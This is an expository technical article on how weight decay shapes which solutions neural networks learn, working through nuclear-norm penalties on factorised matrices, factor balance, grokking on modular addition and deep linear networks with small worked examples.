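# Weight decay and the preference for simple representations in neural networks

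## What does weight decay do, and what makes a representation simple?

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. It dates from the late 1980s and is usually used to limit overfitting, in which a network reproduces its training examples but does badly on new ones. It is still routine, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical strength for large language models. A large network can usually fit its training data in many different ways, and weight decay often favours those in which the network's matrices have few independent directions.

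A neural network is a function containing a large number of adjustable numbers, the weights. Most of them sit in matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights start out random. Each training example pairs an input with a correct output, the label, and a loss function measures how far the network's outputs fall from the labels. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would grow if that weight grew, and training moves every weight a little the other way. Write θ for the list of all weights, L(θ) for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small positive number. One step of plain gradient descent is

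θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

### Many settings fit the same data

This rule does not single out one answer. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that when a network with a single output and n weights is trained on d examples, with n larger than d, the weight settings that fit every example usually form a surface of dimension n − d. With a million weights and ten thousand examples, the surface has 990,000 dimensions.

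Some of this freedom is redundant. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, give the example of a single ReLU neuron that turns an input x into v·max(0, wx). Dividing v by any positive number and multiplying w by the same number does not change the function. For example, v = 8, w = 0.5 and v = 2, w = 2 both compute 4·max(0, x).

Solutions that agree on the training examples can disagree everywhere else. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), standard networks perfectly fitted an image collection after all its labels were replaced with random ones, with no change to the training settings. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the classical account, under which a class of functions simple enough to generalise should have had a high training error on random labels. The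 same networks generalise well when trained on real labels, so limits on what they can express cannot fully explain why they generalise, and something must also select among the solutions that fit the training data.

### The two updates

Weight decay is one candidate for that something. The older way to write it adds a term to the loss, the L2 penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of all squared weights and λ sets the strength. The gradient of this term is λθ, so one step of gradient descent becomes

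θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

Each weight loses the fraction ηλ of itself and then takes its ordinary step. Decoupled weight decay builds the shrinkage into the update directly and leaves the loss alone. If u is whatever step direction the optimiser computes from the loss, then

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηu

Under plain gradient descent, u is ∇L(θ) and the two updates are the same. They differ under Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Adam rescales the L2 penalty's gradient along with the loss gradient, so it shrinks weights with large gradients less. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that in general no choice of L2 strength reproduces the decoupled rule under such an optimiser. They called Adam with the decoupled rule AdamW. Their λ is the fraction of each weight removed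 per step, written ηλ above.

If η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay removes a thousandth of every weight at each step, so a weight that doesn't affect the loss halves in about 700 steps. A weight that helps reduce the loss settles where the decay balances the update from the loss gradient.

### An explicit penalty and an implicit preference

The weight decay formula explicitly penalizes weights but has no term for the function the network computes. Its preference among functions depends on how small the penalty can be for each one. Ongie and Parhi call the lowest penalty over all weight settings that produce a given function its representation cost. The ReLU neuron above can compute 4·max(0, x) with v = 8 and w = 0.5, whose squares sum to 64.25, or with v = 2 and w = 2, whose squares sum to 8, the minimum. When λ = 1, the penalty is half the sum of squares, so the function's representation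 cost is 4.

The smallest L2 penalty with which a model can represent a function depends on its architecture, even between architectures that can compute exactly the same functions. Take the straight line y = mx. A model with one weight must set it to m, for a penalty of m²/2. A model that multiplies two weights, y = uvx, needs uv = m, and the penalty is smallest, at |m|, when the weights are equal in size. Near zero, m²/2 flattens out and puts almost no pressure on a slope that is already small, whereas |m| stays equally steep and can push a weakly useful slope to exactly zero. With matrices in place of the two numbers, the same calculation leads to the nuclear norm. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (2021) makes the general point that the same L2 penalty can have remarkably different effects on functions in different architectures.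 The preference is called "implicit" because it follows from the penalty and the architecture together and is not written down explicitly.

"Implicit bias" also refers to the tendency of gradient descent to favour certain solutions even without a penalty on the weights. Weight decay often favours the same solutions. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) works through several models in which unpenalised gradient descent reaches the same solution as a search for the smallest weights. This overlap makes it hard to tell how much of a result is due to weight decay.

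### Learning addition from 1 + 1 = 2

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The model is linear, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and the loss is the squared error (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the example. Training starts from weights (−1, 1), where the prediction is 0.

The gradient is the same for both weights, so both rise by the same amount and soon get close to (0, 2). The model now fits its one example, and its weights have a squared norm of 0 + 4 = 4. But it ignores the first number and doubles the second instead of adding them, so it gives 10 for 3 + 5.

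At this point the model fits the training data almost perfectly, so further changes to the weights come mainly from weight decay. The loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂ and keeps it close to 2. The difference w₂ − w₁, which started at 2, doesn't affect the loss, so weight decay multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at each step. The weights move along the line of fitting solutions until they reach about (1, 1), with a squared norm of 2. Every solution on this line has the form (1 − k, 1 + k) and squared norm 2 + 2k², so (1, 1) has the smallest norm. With weights (1, 1), the model also adds any two inputs correctly.

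In Musat's runs, the training loss became very low within about 10 steps, while the loss on 100 random test sums took a few hundred. The test loss took longer because the difference between the two weights decays at a rate of λ, which for small λ is far slower than the rate of 4 + λ at which their sum approaches its target. Musat used decay strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 with a penalty that lacks the factor ½, equivalent to λ = 0.02, 0.2 and 0.4 here. Runs with weaker decay took longer to generalise but ended closer to a perfect fit. With unlimited training, both weights settle at 1/(1 + λ/4), so the model's answer to 1 + 1 is 1.82 at λ = 0.4 and 1.99 at λ = 0.02.

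The outcome in Musat's example depends on the true rule and the starting weights. If the true rule had been "double the second number", which also gives 2 for the inputs 1 and 1, the model would have been right at (0, 2), and weight decay would have moved it away from the correct rule. Small weights help only when the rule to be learned has small weights. If training had started from (0, 0), both weights would have risen together straight to (1, 1) without weight decay, so what weight decay removed in the example was left over from the starting point. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, that for a linear model with fewer examples than weights, gradient descent from zero finds the fitting solution of smallest norm.

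### Measuring the directions in a matrix

In that model the inputs are quantities. Many networks instead take symbols, such as words, and their first operation replaces each symbol with a learned vector, its embedding. The embedding matrix holds one row per symbol. Suppose there are two symbols, with embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 2). The embedding matrix is then

M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Multiplying M by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), which is three times as long, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) back. Every matrix has perpendicular directions like these, which it stretches by fixed amounts and sends to directions that are also perpendicular. These amounts are the matrix's singular values, which for M are 3 and 1. Several measures are calculated from them.

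The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, so M has rank 2. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √10 ≈ 3.16. The squared singular values also sum to 10 (9 + 1). The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, 3 + 1 = 4. To compute the Schatten-p norm, we raise each singular value to the power p, add the results, and take the p-th root. Setting p = 2 gives the Frobenius norm, and p = 1 gives the nuclear norm. For M, p = ½ gives (√3 + 1)² ≈ 7.46.

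Rank is a crude measure because it counts a singular value of 0.0001 the same as one of 3. Effective rank is a smooth substitute. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses Roy and Vetterli's formula, which divides each singular value by their total, computes the entropy −Σ s ln s of the resulting shares s, and raises e to that power. For M, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.56, and the effective rank is 1.75. Effective rank ranges from close to 1, when one direction dominates, to the rank itself, when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

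The table compares M with two other matrices whose squared entries also add up to 10.

| Matrix | Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Frobenius | Nuclear | Schatten-½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four entries 1.58 | 3.16 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| M | 3 and 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 3.16 | 4 | 7.46 |
| 2.24 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 2.24 and 2.24 | 2 | 2 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 8.94 |

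The L2 penalty on a single matrix is λ/2 times its squared Frobenius norm, which is the same in all three rows, so the penalty alone does not depend on the number of directions. The nuclear norm differs between the rows, and the Schatten-½ norm differs more sharply. Balzano and colleagues explain that the nuclear norm is the tightest convex approximation to rank, where "convex" means roughly that a search for the minimum cannot get stuck at a point that is only a local minimum. Schatten norms with p below 1 approximate rank more closely but are not convex. They also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms, so mathematicians call them quasi-norms.

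An effective rank means little without its formula, because different formulas give different values for the same matrix. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists several competing formulas, including the stable rank, which divides the squared Frobenius norm by the largest squared singular value. For M, the stable rank is 10/9 ≈ 1.11, while the entropy formula gives 1.75 with plain singular values and 1.38 with squared ones.

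### Three senses of "simple"

Papers on weight decay often describe the solutions it favours as simple, a word that covers at least three properties: small weights, few directions, and a short description. These properties frequently occur together, but a solution can have one without the others.

A matrix with smaller weights can use more directions, as a two-by-two example shows. Suppose we know every entry of [[w, 1], [1, 0]] except w. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) studies this kind of problem, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes how the effective rank behaves. At w = 0, both singular values are 1 and the effective rank is 2, its maximum. As w grows, one singular value grows, the other shrinks towards zero, and the effective rank falls towards 1, reaching 1.06 at w = 10. But the Frobenius norm is √(w²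 + 2) and the nuclear norm is √(w² + 4), and both are smallest at w = 0. Minimising either norm therefore gives the completion with the most evenly spread directions, even though the nuclear norm is a good stand-in for rank in many other problems.

A representation that uses fewer directions can still take longer to describe. If 97 symbols sit at random positions along a line, their embeddings use only one direction, but the shortest way to record them is a list of 97 arbitrary numbers. Spacing the same symbols evenly around a circle requires two directions, but one trigonometric formula then describes all the embeddings.

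The standard measure of a function's complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that, for certain networks, the smallest squared weight norm that suffices to compute a function grows in proportion to K/log₂K. These networks apply the same block repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. Much of the argument depends on fixed precision, which sets a minimum size for any non-zero weight. A small norm therefore means few non-zero weights, which a short program can list. In the other direction, the pattern of which weights are non-zero can encode a program efficiently. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks of fixed depth or weights that can shrink without limit, and it concerns the best possible solution, which training may not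 find. It supports the idea that small weights and short descriptions are related, but does not justify treating them as interchangeable in a standard network.

### Modular addition and grokking

Researchers usually study these preferences with modular addition, because it has a known rule, a finite number of examples and a clear difference between memorising and understanding. The inputs are two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, and the target is (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a clock, for example, p = 12 and 9 + 5 gives 2. The full addition table has p² entries, or p(p + 1)/2 if a + b and b + a count as one. Researchers train the network on part of the table and hold out the rest.

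The network receives each number as a symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. Anything it learns about the numbers must be stored in the embedding matrix and the later layers. In Musat's 2025 version, the network first adds the embeddings of a and b, then uses a nonlinear function and a second matrix to turn the sum into a score for each possible answer. Such a network can fit the training entries as unrelated facts, but then it fails on the held-out entries. It can also arrange its embeddings so that it gives correct answers for the held-out entries, typically by using waves over the residues, called Fourier features.

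Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced this style of experiment in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on tables for addition, division, composing permutations and other operations. Their best-known run used division mod 97, with half the table for training. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and approached 100 per cent only near the millionth. They named this pattern grokking, where a network gets held-out examples right long after it has fitted its training examples. Musat's two-weight model does the same. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, have since produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, have produced it in models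 that are not neural networks.

In the original experiments, weight decay (AdamW with λ = 1) more than halved the amount of training data needed to learn the table of permutations of five objects, compared with most of the alternatives Power and colleagues tried. But all the runs in that comparison stopped at 100,000 steps, so a method that would have generalised later counted as a failure, and the figure reflects speed as well as data efficiency. Decay towards the network's random starting weights instead of zero also helped, though not quite as much. Power and colleagues concluded that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of the benefit.

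Power and colleagues left weight decay out of their million-step Adam run to show how late generalisation can begin.

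## Why does weight decay on multiplied matrices favour low rank?

The L2 penalty on a matrix, like the penalty on the slope of a straight line, depends on whether the model stores it directly or as a product. Suppose a network multiplies two weight matrices to get W = ABᵀ, and weight decay applies to both. The smallest penalty for any A and B that produce a given W is λ times the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values. If W were stored as a single weight matrix, the penalty would be λ/2 times the sum of its squared singular values.

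The two penalties differ most for weak directions. At λ = 1, removing a direction with a singular value of 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.005 if W is a single matrix, but by 0.1 if W is a product. A direction in the product therefore has to reduce the loss twenty times as much to be worth keeping.

Networks multiply matrices directly in several places. One is where an embedding matrix is followed immediately by an output matrix. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in its input, contains two more such products.

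### The smallest penalty for a given product

The proof starts from the singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ. Here S is a diagonal matrix of the non-zero singular values, and the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length one. Write ‖W‖∗ for the nuclear norm, ‖A‖ for the Frobenius norm and Tr for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying W by Uᵀ on the left and V on the right leaves S, so

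‖W‖∗ = Tr(S) = Tr(UᵀABᵀV) = Tr(PᵀQ), where P = AᵀU and Q = BᵀV

The trace of PᵀQ is the sum of the products of matching entries in P and Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most ‖P‖‖Q‖. Multiplying by U keeps only the part of each column of A that lies along the columns of U, which cannot make it longer, so ‖P‖ ≤ ‖A‖. In the same way, ‖Q‖ ≤ ‖B‖. Finally, (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² cannot be negative, so ‖A‖‖B‖ is at most half the sum of the squares. Together,

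‖W‖∗ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

The factors A = U√S and B = V√S reach this bound, where √S contains the square roots of the singular values. Their product ABᵀ is USVᵀ = W. Each factor's squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the singular values, so half the sum of the two squared norms is ‖W‖∗.

For example, the two-by-two matrix with all entries equal to 1 has singular values 2 and 0, so its nuclear norm is 2. It equals ABᵀ for the columns A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 1), and half the sum of their squared entries is also 2. The columns A = (2, 2) and B = (½, ½) give the same matrix, but half the sum of their squared entries is 4.25.

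This result is much older than its use in explaining neural networks. Srebro and Shraibman (2005) stated it as a lemma in *Rank, Trace-Norm and Max-Norm*, part of their work on predicting missing entries in tables, such as people's ratings of products. "Trace-norm" is another name for the nuclear norm.

The factors U√S and V√S satisfy AᵀA = BᵀB, since both sides equal S. Factors with this property are balanced, and any balanced pair reaches the bound. To see why, write

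WWᵀ = ABᵀBAᵀ = A(AᵀA)Aᵀ = (AAᵀ)²

The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, so they are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ. Their sum is Tr(AAᵀ) = ‖A‖², and ‖B‖² is the same because the factors are balanced. Balanced factors are not unique, because applying the same rotation to every row of A and B changes neither W nor the norms.

If training minimises a loss L(ABᵀ) plus the L2 penalty on both factors, the best achievable total is therefore the same as for the problem

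minimise L(W) + λ‖W‖∗

over W directly. Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, give a similar two-step proof and state the condition on width: the inner dimension, the number of columns in A and B, must be at least as large as the smaller side of W. If it is smaller, the product cannot reach full rank, and the search covers only matrices up to the rank it can reach.

Weight decay must also apply to both factors. If the decay strengths are λ₁ and λ₂, the same argument gives a smallest penalty of √(λ₁λ₂)‖W‖∗. This bound is zero if either strength is zero, because training can make the undecayed factor larger and the other smaller without changing W. This argument therefore gives no nuclear-norm penalty for a network whose embeddings are exempt from weight decay, even if its output matrix decays.

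### Training brings the factors into balance

The bound describes the best factors for a given W, but training may settle on other factors or end before it reaches the best ones. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) showed that balance does not depend on reaching the best solution.

Their first result concerns stationary points, where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. Let G be minus the gradient of L with respect to W. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalised loss is −GB + λA for A and −GᵀA + λB for B. At a stationary point,

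λA = GB and λB = GᵀA

Multiplying the equation for A by Aᵀ on the left gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB. Transposing the equation for B and multiplying by B on the right gives λBᵀB = AᵀGB. The right-hand sides are the same, so AᵀA = BᵀB whenever λ is positive. This holds for any differentiable loss, at saddle points as well as minima.

Kobayashi and colleagues then proved that a pair (A, B) is a local minimum of the L2-penalised loss exactly when it is balanced and its product W is a local minimum of the nuclear-norm loss, among matrices whose rank the factors can reach. One half of the proof follows from the inequality. If a balanced pair were not a local minimum, some nearby pair would have a lower L2-penalised loss. Its product would be near W, with a nuclear-norm loss no higher than that, so W could not be a local minimum either. For the other half, any nearby matrix with a lower nuclear-norm loss can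 be split into balanced factors near A and B.

As Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge, Wang and Jacot (2023) had already proved a more general correspondence for products of any number of matrices in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*. Wang and Jacot's version assumes that the inner dimensions are wide enough to represent every possible W. Kobayashi and colleagues' version also covers narrow factors, which are usual in attention.

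The correspondence means that splitting a matrix into two factors does not add bad local minima. If L already has poor local minima, though, training can still end in one. Training two factors can also follow a different path from training a single matrix with a nuclear-norm penalty, even though the possible end points are the same.

Kobayashi and colleagues' other main result concerns the approach to balance. They use gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which time t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. The factors change as

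dA/dt = GB − λA and dB/dt = GᵀA − λB

The product rule then gives

d(AᵀA)/dt = AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA − 2λAᵀA

d(BᵀB)/dt = AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA − 2λBᵀB

The terms containing G are identical, so they cancel in the difference. Writing D for the imbalance AᵀA − BᵀB,

dD/dt = −2λD, so D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0)

The imbalance between AᵀA and BᵀB decays at a rate that depends only on λ, because the gradient of the loss adds the same amount to both, however it changes W. Without weight decay, the imbalance stays at its starting value.

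Suppose the training data keep the slope of the previous section's ReLU neuron, with weights 8 and 0.5, at 4. Half the sum of its squared weights falls from 32.1 to 5.9 by time 1/λ and to 4.04 by time 2/λ, close to 4, the smallest value possible with that slope. If weight decay removes a thousandth of each weight per step, these times are 1,000 and 2,000 steps. From then on, the L2 penalty is almost the same as a nuclear-norm penalty, even if the network is still far from a minimum.

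This derivation requires a differentiable loss, the same λ on both factors and very small steps, because ordinary gradient descent adds an error proportional to η² at each step. The rest of the network may change during training, since that only changes G, which cancels. Kobayashi and colleagues assume that A and B stay bounded in order to conclude that the two penalised losses also converge. Under gradient flow, A and B stay bounded if the loss has a lower limit, because the penalised loss never rises. A loss that can fall without limit, such as −‖ABᵀ‖², can make the weights grow forever despite the decay.

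The evidence for AdamW is weaker, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the terms containing G no longer cancel. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that if AdamW converges completely, it can end at a stationary point of a loss with an L2 penalty of strength ελ, where ε is a small constant that Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero. But this argument holds only when gradients are much smaller than ε, which is 10⁻⁸ in their language-model runs, and noisy training on small batches is unlikely to meet that condition. Their finding of nearly balanced factors in transformers trained with AdamW is better evidence that the effect survives in practice.

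### Filling in a missing entry

A small example shows how the penalty changes what a network predicts. Suppose the training data fix three entries of a matrix and leave the fourth, x, unobserved:

W = [[1, 1], [1, x]]

Every value of x fits the data. Assume that weight decay is weak enough that the three observed entries stay very close to 1, and that training reaches the minimum.

If W is a single matrix, the unobserved entry x appears only in the penalty. The squared Frobenius norm of W is 3 + x², so weight decay shrinks x to zero.

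If W is a product of two factors, weight decay on the factors favours the value of x that minimises the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values. For x below 1, this sum is √((1 − x)² + 4), which falls as x rises. For x above 1, it is 1 + x, which rises. The minimum is therefore at x = 1, where the nuclear norm is 2 and W has rank one. Weight decay on a single matrix instead gives x = 0, where the singular values are 1.618 and 0.618, so the nuclear norm is 2.236 and the rank is two.

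The difference arises because different scores share the same vectors. Suppose the rows of A are the embeddings of two symbols, and the rows of B are vectors for two possible answers. The score for a symbol and an answer is the dot product of their vectors. The free score x is the one for symbol 2 and answer 2, but each of their vectors is also used in a score that the training data fix at 1. Weight decay cannot shrink these vectors to zero without changing those fixed scores.

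At x = 1, the arrangement with the smallest weight penalty gives both symbols the same embedding. They score the same on answer 1 and, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them, on answer 2 as well. At x = 0, the balanced embeddings lie about 66 degrees apart. Keeping the two symbols distinct requires a second direction and larger weights. The preference for low rank thus lets training on one symbol affect the scores of another, which weight decay on a full table of scores cannot do.

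The table of scores can have low rank even when the embedding matrix does not. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* that individual embeddings can have components outside the few directions that matter for the output. In the two-factor model, balance prevents this at a stationary point. The singular values of W are then the squares of those of A, so the embedding matrix has the same rank as the table of scores.

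This also limits the number of directions in the embeddings. Li and Huang prove that in a model with C outputs and an L2 penalty on both the output matrix and the features it multiplies, the features have rank at most C at a stable steady state. With ten possible answers, the embeddings of a thousand symbols would use at most ten directions. The limit barely constrains the embeddings in modular addition, where there are as many answers as symbols. Their proof assumes that the features are free parameters and that the penalty acts on them directly. In most networks, however, earlier layers compute the features, and a nonlinear function sits between the embeddings and the output matrix, so the whole calculation is not a product of matrices.

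### Products of three or more matrices

Some networks multiply more than two matrices in a row. A deep linear network, for example, computes W = W_L⋯W₂W₁ with no nonlinear functions in between. It can represent the same functions as a single matrix, but its L2 penalty favours different ones.

With ordinary numbers, the penalty is smallest when all L factors have the same size. To produce a number m, each factor has size |m|^(1/L), and the squares add up to L|m|^(2/L). For matrices, the same formula applies to each singular value s:

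smallest value of ‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² = L × (sum of s^(2/L) over all singular values)

The sum on the right is the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm of W raised to the power 2/L. (At L = 2 this is the nuclear norm.)

This follows from the result for two factors. At the minimum, every pair of neighbouring factors must be balanced, because otherwise replacing the pair with balanced factors of the same product would lower the total. Balanced neighbours have the same non-zero singular values and their singular vectors align, so a singular value σ in every factor becomes s = σ^L in the product. Each factor contributes the sum of σ² = s^(2/L), so the total is L times that sum. Giving each factor the singular values s^(1/L) achieves this total, provided the inner dimensions are large enough.

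In the notation used here, the penalty on W is therefore λL/2 times the sum of s^(2/L). Wang and Jacot's penalty lacks the factor ½, so their λ is half as large for the same decay. Balzano and colleagues give the constant for half the summed squares as 2/L, but it should be L/2. The two agree at L = 2, but for the product 1 × 1 × 1, where L = 3, half the summed squares is 3/2, not 2/3.

The table applies the formula to the missing-entry example. The ratio is the value at x = 0 divided by the value at x = 1, so a ratio above 1 means the penalty favours x = 1.

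| Factors | Quantity summed | x = 0 | x = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s² | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | s | 2.236 | 2 | 1.12 |
| 3 | s^(2/3) | 2.104 | 1.587 | 1.33 |
| 4 | s^(1/2) | 2.058 | 1.414 | 1.46 |

With two factors, the weight decay penalty is 12 per cent higher for the rank-two completion than for the rank-one completion, and with three it is 33 per cent higher. As the number of factors grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every non-zero singular value, so the sum approaches the rank and the ratio of the two penalties approaches 2.

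### Why the best solution becomes harder to find

A stronger preference for low rank can make the best solution harder to find. The nuclear norm is convex, so if the loss is also convex, every local minimum of the nuclear-norm problem is a global minimum. Wang and Jacot explain that this carries over to a product of two sufficiently wide factors. The L2-penalised loss then has only global minima and strict saddles, which are stationary points where the loss curves downward in some direction. Gradient descent from a random start avoids strict saddles with probability one, so it reaches a global minimum.

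With three or more factors, the exponent 2/L is below 1 and the penalty is no longer convex. Suppose the training data fix only the diagonal of [[1, y], [y, 1]]. With two factors, the nuclear norm is 2 for every y between −1 and 1, so the penalty does not distinguish the identity matrix at y = 0 from the rank-one matrices at y = 1 and y = −1. With three factors, the sum of s^(2/3) is 2 at y = 0 but only 1.587 at y = 1 and y = −1, so the penalty favours the rank-one matrices. It also creates a barrier between these two equally good solutions, which cannot happen in a convex problem because the midpoint of two best solutions is always a best solution too.

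With more than two factors, setting all weights to zero is also a local minimum at any positive λ, as Wang and Jacot note. For example, if three factors each have size δ, their product has size δ³. Increasing the factors from zero to size δ therefore changes the loss by about δ³ but raises the penalty by about δ², so the total rises when δ is small enough. With two factors, both changes are of order δ², so the useful directions can grow if the decay is weak enough.

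Wang and Jacot divide the other minima by rank. Some, like zero, have too few directions to fit the data. Training can avoid these if λ is small, because it first fits the data and only later reduces the weights. Others fit the data with more directions than necessary, and a small λ does not help training avoid them. As λ approaches zero, there is always a local minimum that approaches a matrix that fits the data with the lowest possible rank. But finding such a matrix is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known for all cases, so we should not expect gradient descent to find that minimum reliably.

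Noise from stochastic gradient descent can help lower the rank. Wang and Jacot studied a version that uses one randomly chosen observed entry at each step. Sometimes every entry chosen over many steps comes from the same few columns. Weight decay then shrinks the weights used only for the other columns, leaving a matrix of lower rank. With three or more factors, a direction that has almost vanished does not return, because its loss gradient shrinks faster than its decay. Wang and Jacot proved that, for small enough λ and η, training can jump from a higher-rank region to a lower-rank region but has zero probability of jumping back.

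They tested this on a completion problem with three observed entries,

[[1, y], [ε, 1]]

which has rank one only if y = 1/ε. With three factors and ε = 0.25, they trained with strong decay and a high learning rate until the matrix dropped to rank one, at around step 2,000. They also started separate runs from different points along the way, with decay a hundred times weaker, so that the network could fit the data closely. Runs that started after the drop filled in the missing entry correctly, while runs that started before it did not. At ε = 0.1, none of five three-factor networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five four-factor networks did.

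These jumps do not restore the guarantee. Wang and Jacot warn that the average wait for one can be "absurdly large". Their proof also requires drawing entries independently, whereas most training runs shuffle the data and use each example once per pass. Training for long enough also reduces the rank to one or less, even when fitting the data requires a higher rank, so useful solutions occur only at intermediate times.

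### When the smallest norm gives the wrong completion

When ε is below 1, the completion of Wang and Jacot's matrix with the lowest nuclear norm does not have the lowest rank, as in the previous section's example with an unknown entry w. When yε is at most 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (y − ε)²), so it is smallest at y = ε. For ε = 0.25, this gives [[1, 0.25], [0.25, 1]], with singular values 1.25 and 0.75 and a nuclear norm of 2. The rank-one completion needs y = 4, and its nuclear norm is 4.25. The penalty depends on the size of the entries as well as the number of directions, so it can be higher for a low-rank matrix with large entries than for a matrix of higher rank.

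With three factors, the rank-two completion still has the smaller penalty, since the sum of s^(2/3) is about 1.99 at y = 0.25 and 2.62 at y = 4. The rank-one completion has the smallest penalty only with five or more factors. For the three-factor networks in Wang and Jacot's experiment, y = 4 therefore did not have the lowest penalised loss under the weak decay at the end. The networks that found it had already lost a direction under strong decay and noise, and then fitted the data with the one that remained.

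Even when the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank, it may be wrong. The matrix [[1, 1], [1, 0]] is the table for the logical rule "not both", which gives 0 only when both inputs are true. If the last entry is missing from the training data, a product of two matrices trained with weight decay wrongly fills in a 1. A single matrix fills in the correct 0, but only because weight decay sets every missing entry to 0. The preference for low rank helps when the true table has low rank, and the three observed entries don't show whether it does.

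Which entries are missing also affects which matrix weight decay favours. If the training data fix only the top-left entry of a two-by-two matrix at 1, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm has zeros everywhere else and a norm of 1. The matrix of all ones also has rank one and fits the data, but its nuclear norm is 2. In terms of embeddings, the penalty can connect symbols only through the answers they share. If a symbol never appears in training, no training score depends on its embedding, so weight decay shrinks that embedding to zero.

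Srebro and Shraibman proved a bound on the prediction error for a table's unseen entries when the observed entries are a uniformly random sample. For an n-by-m table, if the nuclear norm divided by √(nm) stays fixed, the number of observations required for a given error grows with n + m, up to logarithmic factors, rather than with the total number of entries, nm. They also showed that guarantees based on the nuclear norm need uniform sampling, unlike guarantees based on rank.

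A matrix can have a low nuclear norm for its size without having low rank, because the nuclear norm measures an average over the whole matrix. A small, complicated block inside a large, simple matrix adds little to that average but can greatly increase the rank. Srebro and Shraibman constructed tables of plus and minus signs that matrices with a low nuclear norm for their size can reproduce but low-rank matrices cannot. If most of the observations come from the complicated block, a low nuclear norm for the whole matrix barely restricts the predictions there.

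## Does the preference for simple solutions extend to nonlinear networks?

Weight decay also favours simple solutions in nonlinear networks, but what counts as simple depends on the architecture. With one hidden layer, the L2 penalty is lowest for functions that bend little. In very deep networks, it is lowest for functions that reduce their input to a few numbers before computing the output. Stochastic gradient descent adds a separate tendency towards low-rank weight matrices.

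The nuclear-norm result does not directly apply to networks with a ReLU between two matrices, because the product of the matrices no longer determines what the network computes. Tan and colleagues show that a ReLU network reduces to a linear model as long as the set of neurons active on each training example does not change. They do not prove that training ever reaches such a phase, so the general case requires other arguments.

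### One hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer and one output computes

f(x) = Σ vᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + c

Each neuron has a vector of input weights wᵢ, an output weight vᵢ and a bias bᵢ, which sets the point where the neuron switches on. As with a single ReLU neuron, multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number and dividing vᵢ by it leaves the function unchanged. By the same inequality as for two matrix factors,

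½(vᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²) ≥ |vᵢ|‖wᵢ‖

Rescaling a neuron changes the left side but not the right, and the two sides are equal when |vᵢ| = ‖wᵢ‖. The best rescaling therefore reduces the L2 penalty to λ times the sum of |vᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ over all neurons. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) write this as an L1 penalty (a sum of absolute values), which is λΣ|vᵢ| if every wᵢ has length one. They leave the biases out of the penalty and note that including them would substantially change the results.

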